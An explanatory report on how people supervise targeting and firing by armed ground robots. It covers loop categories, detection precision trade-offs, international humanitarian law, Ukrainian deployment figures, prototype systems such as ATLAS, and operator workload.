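# Human supervision of autonomous targeting and firing in armed ground robots

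## Armed ground robots and the people who supervise them

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no person aboard. A person steers it from a distance, software steers it, or both do. An armed UGV carries a weapon, usually a machine gun or a grenade launcher on a motorised mount. Its operator watches through its cameras and may be many kilometres away.

Remote-controlled weapons on land are more than a century old. French troops received explosive-carrying crawlers in 1915, and in the 1930s the Soviet Union built the Teletank, a small tank with a machine gun that a crew in a second tank controlled by radio. With those machines, a person did all the looking and aiming. Target recognition software can now detect objects in sensor data and classify them as, for example, "person" or "tank". When connected to a motorised gun mount, it can keep the barrel on a moving figure until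 somebody decides whether to shoot. Commanders usually expect a person to make that decision, so the gunner becomes a supervisor of the machine's detection and aiming.

### The parts of the machine

Most ground robots run on wheels or tracks, which are cheap, simple and easy to find spares for, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), though infantry can climb and wade where these vehicles get stuck. In Ukraine, most look like flatbed trolleys on tracks, according to Noone's *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (2026).

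The remote weapon station on top is a gun mount with cameras and sensors that a person can aim and fire from a distance. Such mounts automated much of the gunner's work well before the current wave of AI. The US Army's M153, described in *Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station (CROWS)* (2012), keeps the gun steady while the vehicle moves and has a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder. Its software tracks a target automatically and calculates how far ahead of it to aim, and the crew can program no-fire zones. But the Army fits this station to crewed vehicles, where the gunner sits close to the gun and can open a hatch to look around, which the operator of a UGV cannot do.

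A data link carries video to the operator and commands back to the robot. Enemy jamming, bad weather or a hill can interrupt a radio link. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range, and shrapnel or rough ground can cut it, as RAND explains. Ukraine also uses Starlink satellite terminals, which hold a connection for much longer than ordinary radio but can also be jammed, according to Noone.

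The operator works at a station with a screen and a set of controls. Unless someone else supplies a second view, the operator knows the scene only through the link to the robot, and the equipment determines the angle, sharpness and delay of what comes through. Aerial drones often provide that second view. In an attack near Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine, operators used three aerial drones alongside two UGVs armed with machine guns.

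### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a selected target, from the decision to fire until the firing ends. The work around it has seven steps. In an invented example, a robotic tracked carrier with a machine gun watches a tree line beside a village field at dusk.

1. Search: the cameras sweep the trees and the field.
2. Detect: a warm shape stands out from the background in the thermal image.
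3. Identify: software or the operator settles what the shape is. It could be a deer, a villager, or a soldier of either side.
4. Select: out of everything in view, one object becomes the target.
5. Authorise: a person with the authority to do so approves the use of force against it.
6. Fire: the mount holds its aim and the gun fires a burst.
7. Assess: the operator checks what the burst did, whether the target is still a threat and whether the fire hit anyone else, and then stops or begins again.

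Authorisation is the fifth step, and the operator can correct only some of the errors made in the first four. The operator can refuse a target that the software has marked wrongly, but if the search misses two children behind a hedge, they won't be on the screen when the operator decides whether to approve the shot. A second or two between approval and firing is also long enough for a soldier to drop a rifle and raise both hands, so a shot that was right to approve can be wrong by the time the gun fires.

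### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about these weapons classify them by the human's role in this sequence. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system engages targets by itself, and a person can intervene only to stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the engagement once someone has activated the system.

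If the operator does nothing, a robot with a human in the loop does not fire, whereas one with a human on the loop does. A broken data link has the same effect as an idle operator. When jamming cuts the link, a robot that needs approval for every shot becomes useless, which is good for bystanders but a serious drawback for the army that sent it. If the robot can fire without approval, nobody can stop it while the link is down, unless its designers have made it hold fire. The military drawback explains much of the interest in autonomy. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher whom Noone interviewed, expects Ukraine to work hard on fully autonomous ground robots as an answer to jamming.

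These labels fit functions better than whole vehicles. A UGV might drive itself down a track with nobody watching and still need approval for each shot. National rules and UN negotiations also use their own categories. The US category of semi-autonomous weapon systems, for example, covers those that engage only targets a human operator has selected.

### Competence, and three ways to hit the wrong person

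Competence means how reliably a system targets and fires correctly in the conditions where its users deploy it. A robot that labels people correctly on an open range at noon may do badly in a village at dusk, even with the same software.

A competence failure occurs when a system works as built but produces a wrong result because it cannot handle the situation. It is easy to confuse with a malfunction, in which a part breaks, and with operator error, in which the person makes the mistake.

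Suppose the sensor that measures the angle of a robot's gun mount has slipped by one degree. The software correctly marks an enemy soldier 400 metres away, the operator rightly approves, and the burst lands about seven metres to one side, where a villager is standing. This is a malfunction, and a technician can find it by checking the mount.

On another evening, all the parts work. The software marks two figures and correctly labels one as a soldier with a rifle and the other as an unarmed person. The operator means to select the soldier but selects the box marking the unarmed person. The error is the operator's, although a better screen layout might have prevented it.

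Now a farmer walks home along the trees with a long-handled hoe over one shoulder. In the thermal image, the hoe is a thin straight line at about the same angle as a slung rifle. The software labels the farmer "armed person" with high confidence, and the operator approves. This is a competence failure. No component is faulty, so no warning light comes on, and the box around the farmer looks exactly like the boxes the software has correctly drawn around soldiers all week.

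An investigator might still record the farmer's death as operator error, since a person approved the shot. Whether that would be fair depends on whether the operator had enough time and a good enough picture to recognize the hoe. Armed forces do plan for failures in general. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets guidelines meant to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. But maintenance and drill, the usual remedies for worn parts and careless operators, would do little to prevent a hoe from being misidentified.

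### What the law asks about a person

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has three rules that apply to every shot. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is unlawful or that the harm would be excessive.

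Recognising a tank is a large part of determining whether it can lawfully be attacked, but recognising a person is a much smaller part, because people can gain or lose legal protection without changing shape. The law forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), including soldiers who have surrendered.

Surrender is an act whose signs vary with the setting. Case Matrix Network, an organisation that supports the prosecution of international crimes, has compiled the kinds of evidence that can prove it. A ship's crew may cease fire and lower the flag, or take to the lifeboats. An aircrew may waggle the wings and open the cockpit. Software might learn to recognise a white flag as an object. Boarding lifeboats is harder to interpret because crews also do it in drills, and only the circumstances show whether they are surrendering.

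A wounded soldier may not lawfully be attacked if the injury has left them incapacitated and so incapable of self-defence, but one who is hurt and still shooting remains a lawful target. A thermal camera may show much the same outline for a person lying still in the grass whether they are unconscious, hiding or taking aim, although the law treats these cases differently.

Even if the software had correctly reported the farmer as a "person with hoe", that would not have established whether the farmer was a lawful target. Soldiers dig trenches with spades and are lawful targets while they dig, and in some places civilians carry rifles to guard their livestock. The object a person holds is evidence, sometimes weak, of whether they are a civilian and what they are doing. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty that binds most states, requires attackers to presume that a person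 is a civilian in case of doubt, so somebody has to notice when there is doubt.

Proportionality and precautions depend even more on information outside the image. To weigh harm against advantage, someone must know how much the shot would contribute to the commander's plan. To take feasible precautions, someone must judge whether waiting half a minute or looking from another angle would resolve the doubt. Distance could make waiting easier, because the robot has no crew in danger and its operator can hold fire at less risk than a soldier in the same field. But distance also leaves the operator with only the image to judge by.

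### How many robots, and how many of them shoot

The fullest public figures come from Ukraine. Its Defence Ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*). It counted 31,398 in October (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*) and 31,769 in November, which brought the year's total to 203,019 (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*). Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said 25,000 ground robots were under contract in the first half of 2026 (Developments Today, *Ground robots are becoming a larger part of Ukraine’s war effort*), while Noone put the working fleet at several thousand in September. The mission counts come from a government at war, and units have a reason to report every run because each successful mission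 earns them points that buy equipment (Farrell, 2026). Specialists from a state defence-technology body check the entries, but trips that end with a wrecked robot may not be counted.

Very little of this activity is shooting. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a ground robot battalion, about 95 percent of tasks are supply or evacuation of the wounded and 2 percent are combat, according to Bidochko's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026). The national totals don't show the combat share for the whole army, because sources describe them differently. Farrell includes strikes among the robots' missions and calls the vast majority simple supply runs, while Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) presents the same 31,398 missions as supply and evacuation only. If the brigade's 2 percent held everywhere, there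 would have been about 630 combat missions in October. That is probably too many for all of them to be assaults, because UNITED24 Media reported in September that robots with gun turrets had carried out dozens of assault missions by then.

Some armed missions are still ambitious. Ukrainian officers say one remote-controlled UGV with a machine gun held a position for 45 days in late 2025, according to Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. A year later, Russian sources described an assault by 28 armed robots, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones beat it back. Russia also has many ground robots, but the figures for its losses conflict. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground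 robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) points out that Ukraine claims more than 4,000 hits on them in 2026 alone, yet its General Staff lists only 3,213 since 2022.

People still control most ground robots by teleoperation, in which a person steers, aims and fires remotely. In April 2026 RAND found that the robots mostly used autonomy for narrow tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen. Autonomy has begun to move beyond such tasks. According to Bidochko, in July a Ukrainian brigade landed a robot carrying a machine gun and an AI-assisted targeting system on the Kinburn Spit, on the Black Sea coast.

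An operator who aims by hand gives no separate approval, because the same person finds the target, judges it, aims the gun and fires. When software finds the target and aims, approval becomes a separate step, which may take only the press of a button. This raises the question of what a person's approval adds to a shot that a machine has prepared.

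## How a ground robot finds, identifies and aims at a target

Before an operator approves a shot, software may already have detected an object in the image, classified it, tracked it from frame to frame, ranked it against everything else in view and aimed the gun. Some designs combine two of these five steps in one program, and on many robots a person still does several by hand. Each step passes on a short result and discards most of the detail that would show whether the result is right.

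### One figure at the tree line

Detection software takes daylight or thermal video and draws boxes around the parts of the picture that resemble something it has learned to find. It can mistakenly box an object such as a tree stump, in which case the operator can dismiss the box. It can also fail to box a person, an error the operator cannot correct.

Misses are more likely at longer distances because the figure is smaller in the image. Suppose the camera's view is ten degrees wide and the software works on an image 640 pixels across. At 400 metres, the view covers about 70 metres of ground, or about nine pixels per metre. The farmer is some 15 pixels tall, and the handle of the hoe is about a third of a pixel thick. A rifle is thicker around the magazine, by a pixel or two. A sharper sensor or zooming in helps, but a zoomed camera no longer covers the rest of the field.

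Classification software gives the pixels inside a box a score and a label from a list that the developers fixed in advance. If the list has "person" and "armed person" but nothing for a person carrying a tool, the software has to give a farmer carrying a tool one of those two labels. The software also learns whatever separates the classes in its training pictures, which may not be what a soldier would look for. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, suspect that image software learns some of the scenery along with military vehicles, because the vehicles appear in such similar surroundings. Similarly, if most of the armed people in a training set stood beside trees, a farmer standing beside trees could get a higher score for "armed person".

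Tracking links the boxes in successive frames, so that the software treats a figure leaving the trees as the same one that entered them. It estimates the figure's path, speed and next position. It can also filter out brief mistakes, since a label that lasts for one frame probably means little. The dangerous error is a swap, in which the software joins the paths of two different people. For example, a farmer walks behind a wall, a soldier comes out at the other end, and the software treats them as one person. If the operator has approved a shot at a soldier and the software then swaps him for a farmer, the gun follows the farmer. Developers have little public material for testing this. *Tracking the Unseen* (2026) reports that no public military video dataset contains severe occlusion, meaning targets that other objects largely or wholly hide. The researchers had to make clips in which soldiers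 vanish behind obstacles and reappear.

Prioritising means ranking the tracked objects, for example by class, distance and movement. Every earlier mistake carries over into the ranking, and the ranking rule can add new ones. A rule that favours near targets would rank the mislabelled farmer at 400 metres above a real machine-gunner at 600 metres.

The robot aims by calculating angles for the gun mount from the chosen target's tracked position, the distance measured by a laser rangefinder and the vehicle's motion. Engineers could do this well long before they could trust a robot to find and identify targets. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Killer Robots*, Robert Testa, technical lead for remote weapons at the US Army's Picatinny Arsenal, said the Army could "easily" make the gun mounts of the time aim and fire by themselves, but that their sensors and processors would give "little or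 no assurance to what was engaged".

Aiming can also go wrong. The laser may measure the distance to a hedge in front of the farmer, and the video may reach the operator late. Testa's group wanted to keep the video delay to a quarter of a second at most, which is roughly when people start to notice it. In that time a running person covers more than a metre, and a gun firing ten rounds a second fires two or three. If the system has wrongly labelled the farmer as a target, better aiming makes the burst more likely to hit the farmer.

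### "Armed person" and "lawful target"

Developers can build a training set for "armed person" because people labelling the images can usually see whether someone has a rifle, but they cannot build one for "lawful target" because a person's legal status depends on more than an image shows. Similarly, correctly identifying a tank as a T-72 does not establish which side its crew is on, because Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72. A target marker on a screen can therefore only mean that the object belongs to a class that somebody chose in advance to treat as hostile.

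In 2020, the US Army let reporters try a prototype targeting system called ATLAS on a gunnery range. The software's list of targets contained dummy infantry, dummy vehicles and a real pick-up truck, according to Breaking Defense (2020). On a public road, such software could recognise a pick-up truck perfectly without identifying its driver.

### Why the ground is harder than the sky or the sea

An aircraft appears against the sky and a ship against water. Few other things look like them, and airliners and large merchant ships broadcast their identity by radio. Only a few kinds of object could be in the sky, but recognition can still go wrong. Militarnyi's *Sky Sentinel* explains that the first technical challenge for the makers of Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian anti-aircraft gun turret, is telling a bird from a drone.

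A ground robot's camera sits perhaps a metre or two above the soil, where grass, fences, parked cars and wreckage can obstruct its view. Sun-warmed stones and running engines stand out in a thermal image just as bodies do. Sight lines are also short. In a village, a person can cross from a doorway to a wall in two or three seconds, which gives the tracking software few frames and the operator hardly any time to think. Soldiers of both armies and villagers look alike because they have the same shape and body heat, and in winter they may all wear heavy dark coats.

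How much partial concealment hurts recognition depends on what hides the vehicle. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested models on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with simulated obstructions laid over them. One model identified 81 percent of the clear photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to about 59 percent when broad vertical bars covered about 80 percent of the picture, and to about 21 percent when thin streaks imitating rain covered the same share. The researchers also mapped which parts of the picture most influenced a related model's answers. With a solid obstruction, these were still the visible parts of the vehicle, but under heavy streaks most of the influence shifted to the background.

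Clutter has long caused false alarms. In the early 2000s, the National Academies' *Autonomous Behavior Technologies* reviewed what unmanned ground vehicles could perceive, mainly for driving. It found that software with a high chance of detecting pedestrians in towns also raised many false alarms. Software has improved greatly since then, but every detector still involves a trade-off between missed detections and false alarms.

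### How many of the alerts are right

Three measures describe that trade-off. The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of real targets that the system flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of non-targets that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are real targets.

Suppose a robot's sensors pick out 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets. (Here "lawful" is the truth as an all-knowing observer would record it.) The system has a detection rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 3 percent. Of the 20 targets it flags 19. Of the 980 other objects it flags 3 percent, or about 29. So there are about 48 alerts, and

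precision = 19 / (19 + 29.4) ≈ 0.39.

Only about 39 percent of the alerts are correct, although both of the system's rates seem good. Other objects outnumber targets by 49 to 1, so the system raises more false alerts than correct ones even though it flags only a small share of those objects and nearly all of the targets. An operator who approved every alert would direct fire at more non-targets than targets.

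The developer or the army can change this balance by moving a threshold. The software gives each object a score and raises an alert when the score passes the threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the targets and more of everything else. With invented but plausible figures for the same 1,000 objects, the trade looks like this:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
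|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Middle | 95% | 3% | 19 | 29 | 39% |
| High | 80% | 0.5% | 16 | 5 | 77% |

The high threshold spares the operator most of the false alarms but leaves four enemy soldiers unmarked, who may kill infantry advancing behind the robot. The low threshold finds almost every soldier but gives the operator many more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to flag a villager than to miss a soldier, so whoever sets it makes part of the judgement about force before the operator starts work.

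Moving the robot to a place with fewer targets lowers its precision, even if the software stays the same. At the middle setting, on a trench line that civilians have left, where 200 of the 1,000 objects are lawful targets, the system flags 190 targets and 24 other objects, so 89 percent of its alerts are right. In a village where only two of the 1,000 objects are targets, it flags about two targets and 30 other objects, so about 6 percent are right. An operator who learned to trust the alerts on the trench line would be badly misled in the village.

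A published precision score means little unless the reader knows what share of the test images contained a target. A civilian weapon detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reached 94.3 percent precision and 90.2 percent recall on 2,191 test images. Only 444 of those images had no weapon in them, whereas most street camera footage shows no weapon. As a rough estimate, if each of the other images contained one weapon and false alarms were spread evenly across the whole set, the detector raised about 95 false alarms, or 43 per thousand images. At the same rates, if only 20 images in a thousand showed a weapon, it would find 18 of them and still raise 43 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 29 percent. The system also applies a stricter score filter and requires a detection to appear in several frames, which should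 remove some of the false alarms but add a short delay.

### What recent tests have measured

Most researchers who test detectors report *average precision*, a score from 0 to 100 that summarises how much precision the detector keeps as the threshold falls and the detection rate rises. A score of 30 does not mean that the software finds 30 percent of the targets. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box closely enough. In the lenient version of the score, the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the area they cover together. The strict version averages the results over a range of tighter overlap requirements.

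In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of freely available detection software on footage close to a ground robot's view. The 3,316 video frames came from a military site in France and a test facility in Norway, and contained 10,683 labelled people and vehicles, some partly hidden by trees or rain. On footage from the ground, the best model scored 29.7 on the lenient measure. On the strict measure, the best score fell from 58.9 for objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels to 8.1 for objects smaller than 32 by 32. The farmer, 15 pixels tall, would be in the smaller group.

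The software had trained mostly on civilian pictures, so these scores do not measure how well any army's weapon performs. Some of the lost marks were also for harmless errors, such as drawing a box around a tank that left out its barrel. The models scored lower on drone footage than on ground footage, partly because the objects in it were smaller, so putting the camera in the air does not remove the problem. But all the drone footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the test cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place. Liezenga and colleagues merged civilian and military vehicles into one class and noted that a human operator would have to judge the threat.

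Military training data greatly raises the scores, as long as the targets look like the training pictures. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. On the strict measure, it scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Adding training pictures in which an AI image editor had painted camouflage onto the vehicles raised the second score to 69.9, a large gain that still closed less than half of the gap. The test photographs were mostly close-ups with the vehicle in plain view, so the hard part was identifying the vehicle. The test did not cover finding one at the far side of a field.

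Training can make a model more accurate on clear photographs but less robust to bad weather. Van Woerden and colleagues retrained only the last stage of another model on military vehicles, which raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6 to 88.0 percent. Its robustness to simulated snow fell from 54 to 36, on a scale where 100 means that snow does not reduce accuracy. A buyer who compared the two versions only on clear photographs would choose the retrained one.

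Accuracy on combat footage is also hard to predict. Alblas and colleagues took the model that had correctly identified 81 percent of the clear photographs in van Woerden and colleagues' test, and gave it 289 vehicle images cropped from three videos filmed in Ukraine. The model only had to name the broad kind of vehicle, such as a truck or an armoured personnel carrier, rather than the exact type. It was right for 81 percent of the images from one video, 88 percent from another and 45 percent from the third, which had poor picture quality. Three videos are far too few to set an expected error rate for the front, but they show how widely accuracy can vary between camera feeds. The test did not measure whether the model could find the vehicles, because the images had already been cropped around them.

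None of these four tests distinguishes armed people from unarmed ones, and in three of them the military images show only vehicles. None continues to the point of aiming a gun at the target. Armies may have better unpublished results. The public evidence is strongest for recognising large vehicles in clear view and weakest for recognising people at a distance, the targets a robot with a machine gun is most likely to face.

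### What real systems leave to people

South Korea's SGR-A1, first prototyped in 2006, is a fixed sentry gun designed for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip of land between South and North Korea. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) reports that it uses a low-light camera and pattern recognition software to tell humans from animals and other objects. The system treats anyone in the zone as an enemy, without trying to recognise soldiers. It prompts the person for a spoken access code and, if there is no answer, can sound an alarm or fire rubber bullets or live ammunition. Inferring a person's status from their location is safer in a closed military zone than in a village, but it can still be wrong, because North Korean soldiers have crossed the zone to defect.

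Sources disagree about whether the SGR-A1 can fire on its own. Velez-Green, an analyst writing for Lawfare, described it as able to identify and destroy targets autonomously. Its manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, said in 2010 that it could watch automatically but not fire automatically at what it detected. Both may be describing real features, since a gun can have an automatic mode that its owner never switches on. Secrecy around the project has kept outsiders from resolving the disagreement.

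C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the whole sequence in the prototype Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS). A rotating infrared sensor scanned the range, and software picked out possible targets and showed small pictures of them down the left side of a touchscreen. The software did not yet rank the targets, though that upgrade was planned, so the operator chose which picture to touch first. The turret then aimed its 50 mm gun at the centre of the chosen object, and the system suggested ammunition and a type of fire. The operator could accept the suggestion and pull the trigger, change the settings or break off. In an Abrams tank of the time, the commander and gunner did all of this by hand, from searching for the target to measuring its distance with a laser.

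For ATLAS, the Army asked industry for a system that could acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than a crew working by hand, Army Technology reported. A video by Thompson (2020), in *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, advertises three engagements in the time of one. Neither figure measures how many of the suggested targets were correct. By late October 2020, 44 soldiers had tried the system, none of them with live ammunition. In a later test on an Abrams tank, commanders still selected the targets, the weapon and the ammunition, according to The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System*.

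In September 2020, the Army tried similar functions on robots during Project Convergence, a set of trials at Yuma, Arizona. *Army robots hunt tanks in project* (Breaking Defense, 2020) describes a ground robot that entered a mock town, spotted "enemy" forces and opened fire after a human approved. Its software then identified a T-72 tank beyond the range of the robot's weapons, and the robot called in artillery after a second approval. A separate program, FIRESTORM, compared the available weapons and recommended one for each threat. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the exercise, called the computer vision "nascent, but it is working".

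The trial conditions made the software's task easier. Its targets included mock-ups spread across the desert range, according to Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert the Army prepares to fight much faster*. Testers also changed the algorithms during the six weeks of trials, according to the U.S. Army's *The most important thing the Army is doing*. That is a sensible way to develop a prototype, but the trials therefore showed mainly that the parts could work together. They provided much less evidence of how the software would perform in an unfamiliar place where civilians, such as farmers, were present.

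The Norwegian company Kongsberg mounted its PROTECTOR remote weapon station on the THeMIS, an Estonian tracked robot, and fired a Javelin anti-tank missile from it at a test in Alabama. Kongsberg told C4ISRNET for its article *Anti-tank robot tanklets and the future of lethal autonomy* that engagements were "strictly human in the loop" and that every other operation could have some form of assistance. The company also said that such robots would need aids for scanning an area and for tracking and recognising targets to reach their full potential, and it offered these as part of a future toolkit. Kongsberg's phrase means that a human fires, but it does not limit how much of the finding and identifying software can do.

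The most automated targeting in regular use is on Ukrainian gun turrets, which mostly fire at aircraft. More than ten military units have a turret that detects a drone, tracks it and calculates its flight path, and the operator then confirms the engagement with one button, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret*. C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine unveils AI turret to counter relentless drone strikes* quotes UNITED24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, as saying that the larger Sky Sentinel turret locks on, calculates the shot and fires "All on its own". That description comes from a fundraiser and does not establish what crews allow the turret to do in service.

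An automatic shot at a drone in open sky puts fewer bystanders at risk than a shot along a village street, although bullets that miss still fall to the ground. The one-button turret may not be used only against drones, because it is also meant for ground targets. Unmanned Airspace reports that the Ukrainian company UFORCE makes the turret, and that it has a 7.62 mm machine gun, a range of up to 800 metres and AI-assisted recognition of both aerial and ground targets. The ministry's announcement covers only its use against drones and gives no detection or false alarm rate.

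## How the firing decision is divided between operator and machine

An operator who presses the fire button may be making nearly all of the firing decision or very little of it, depending on whether the operator or the machine found the target, which of them chose it, and what the gun does if nobody presses the button. Designers divide the work in five main ways, and some robots can switch between them.

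### Five arrangements

In *teleoperated fire*, a person makes the whole decision. The operator of the robot at the tree line turns the camera, notices the farmer, judges what the farmer is carrying, aims and pulls the trigger. The operator knows only what the cameras and any drone overhead have shown, but has watched the farmer throughout and knows which parts of the field nobody has checked. When the operator releases the trigger, the gun stops after a brief delay caused by the link. This is the fullest form of human-in-the-loop control, and it takes up nearly all of the operator's attention.

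In the next arrangement, *a human picks the target and the machine tracks and aims*. The operator marks a person on the screen, and the software keeps the barrel pointed at them. The operator decides whom to shoot and when, and knows why they chose that person. Ten seconds later, the operator can be less sure that the marker is still on the same person, because the tracker may have switched to someone else. The operator can remove the marker or hold fire at any point before the shot. This weapon would count as semi-autonomous under US policy.

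When *the machine nominates and a human approves*, the software also searches for targets. The operator sees a box, a label and perhaps a ranking, and the gun fires only if the operator approves. But the operator may know little about the rest of the scene and nothing about people the software failed to flag. The operator's share of the decision also depends on how much the machine has done before the alert appears. If the alert only marks part of the image, the operator still has to look, judge and aim, but if the gun is already on the target, the operator only has to approve the shot.

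A machine that *fires unless vetoed* puts the human on the loop. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a version of this in an aircraft simulator. At its most automated setting, the computer armed and fired the weapons of four simulated aircraft whenever the situation met preset rules. Before each action, a box on the screen gave the operator 30 seconds to cancel it. Under this arrangement, a shot that isn't cancelled in time goes ahead even if nobody has judged the target. The record is the same whether the operator studied the target and agreed or was looking at another aircraft.

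Finally, *the machine may fire within limits set beforehand*, usually an area, a period and a type of target, with the human out of the loop for each engagement. Suppose a commander activates the robot at ten in the evening for two hours, in the field east of the road, against anything the software labels "armed person". At ten past eleven, the farmer comes out with the hoe to clear a blocked ditch. The commander activated the robot knowing the map and the latest reports, but that knowledge is now 70 minutes old and does not include the farmer. The commander can switch the robot off if the link works and there is a reason to, but cannot refuse individual shots.

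The limits matter a great deal in this last arrangement because whoever writes them is judging in advance everyone who might enter the area. A limit such as "armoured vehicles on a road that civilians have left" gives the software an easier task and exposes fewer bystanders than "armed people near a village".

### How much time an operator has

Any chance to shoot lasts for a limited time. The window closes when the target reaches cover, for example, or when an enemy soldier starts firing at the infantry behind the robot. Several other things use up part of that window before the operator can judge the target:

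time to judge = window − link delay − time for the software to detect − time to notice and look − time to act

The link delay has two parts, because the picture has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back. With invented figures for two targets, the budget looks like this:

| | Soldier sprinting between two walls | Figure walking along the tree line |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 4 s | 60 s |
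| Link delay, both ways | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Software detects and labels the figure | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Operator notices the alert and finds the figure | 1 s | 1 s |
| Operator presses the button | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Left for judgement | 1.5 s | 57.5 s |

Suppose it takes five seconds of watching to tell a hoe from a rifle. The operator can easily do that for the figure at the tree line, but not for the one between the walls. If the link delay rose from half a second to two seconds, the operator would have no time to judge the sprinting figure.

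In a second and a half, an operator can read a label and press a button but can hardly check whether the label is right. The operator therefore has to decide in advance when to approve, perhaps whenever the label is "armed person" and nothing looks badly wrong. Approval becomes a reflex that carries out a decision made earlier, when the operator formed the habit or a commander ordered it.

From then on, the approvals are only about as accurate as the alerts, and in the earlier example with the middle threshold, most alerts were wrong. Each engagement would still have a human approval on record. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, can produce the same result even when the operator has time to look.

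An operator could also learn the opposite habit of refusing to authorize fire whenever there is too little time to be sure. This is acceptable when the enemy can only destroy a robot, but much harder to accept when the robot is covering soldiers who will be under fire if it does not shoot.

Commanders can sometimes give the operator more time to decide. If a drone has followed a group of soldiers for ten minutes, the operator can do much of the judging before the soldiers come into the gun's view. Faster software also frees a few seconds, but an army may use them to fire more shots, as the advertising for the ATLAS prototype promised, instead of giving the operator longer to examine each target.

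### How many robots one person can supervise

Armies short of soldiers would like one operator to run several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed *fan-out* as an estimate of how many robots a person can operate effectively at once. It depends on two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Then

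fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, fan-out is 60/20 + 1 = 4. After spending 20 seconds on one robot, the operator has 60 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough time to spend 20 seconds on each of three others. In teleoperation the neglect time is close to zero, so fan-out is close to one.

Four robots would keep this operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Three robots would take up 75 percent of this operator's time, so even three are slightly too many by that standard.

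Measurements of fan-out, the number of robots one operator can control at once, vary widely. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan for themselves and 1.66 for robots that could not. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), on a military swarm project, cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots. Moving a whole group of robots with a single command saves a great deal of interaction time, but the operator must still check each person separately to establish whether they are a soldier.

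Interactions can last longer than twenty seconds. In the pilot studies of inspection drones for *FleetScape* (2026), people took about 51 seconds to replan the drones' routes and about 38 seconds to deal with a warning by manual control, including the time to understand the situation. Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the robot, and Olsen and Goodrich explain that it shrinks as the surroundings become more complicated. An armed robot needs attention whenever somebody walks into view, which may happen every few minutes on an empty road and every few seconds in a village.

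The formula's main weakness is that it uses averages. Suppose three of the four robots each detect a figure at once, each figure takes 20 seconds to judge, and all three windows close after 30 seconds. If the operator spends the full 20 seconds on the first figure, ten remain for the second and none for the third. Dividing the time equally would give each figure ten seconds, half of what it needs. If the robots require approval, they will not fire on the unexamined figure, which may be bad for the infantry nearby. If they fire unless vetoed, they will shoot that person without any human having looked.

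Such overlaps are common even when the operator has plenty of spare time. If contacts arrive at random, one every 80 seconds on average, and each takes 20 seconds to handle, the operator is busy only a quarter of the time. Even so, about 22 percent of contacts will be followed by another within 20 seconds. Real contacts bunch together more than this, because soldiers usually attack in groups and at a chosen moment.

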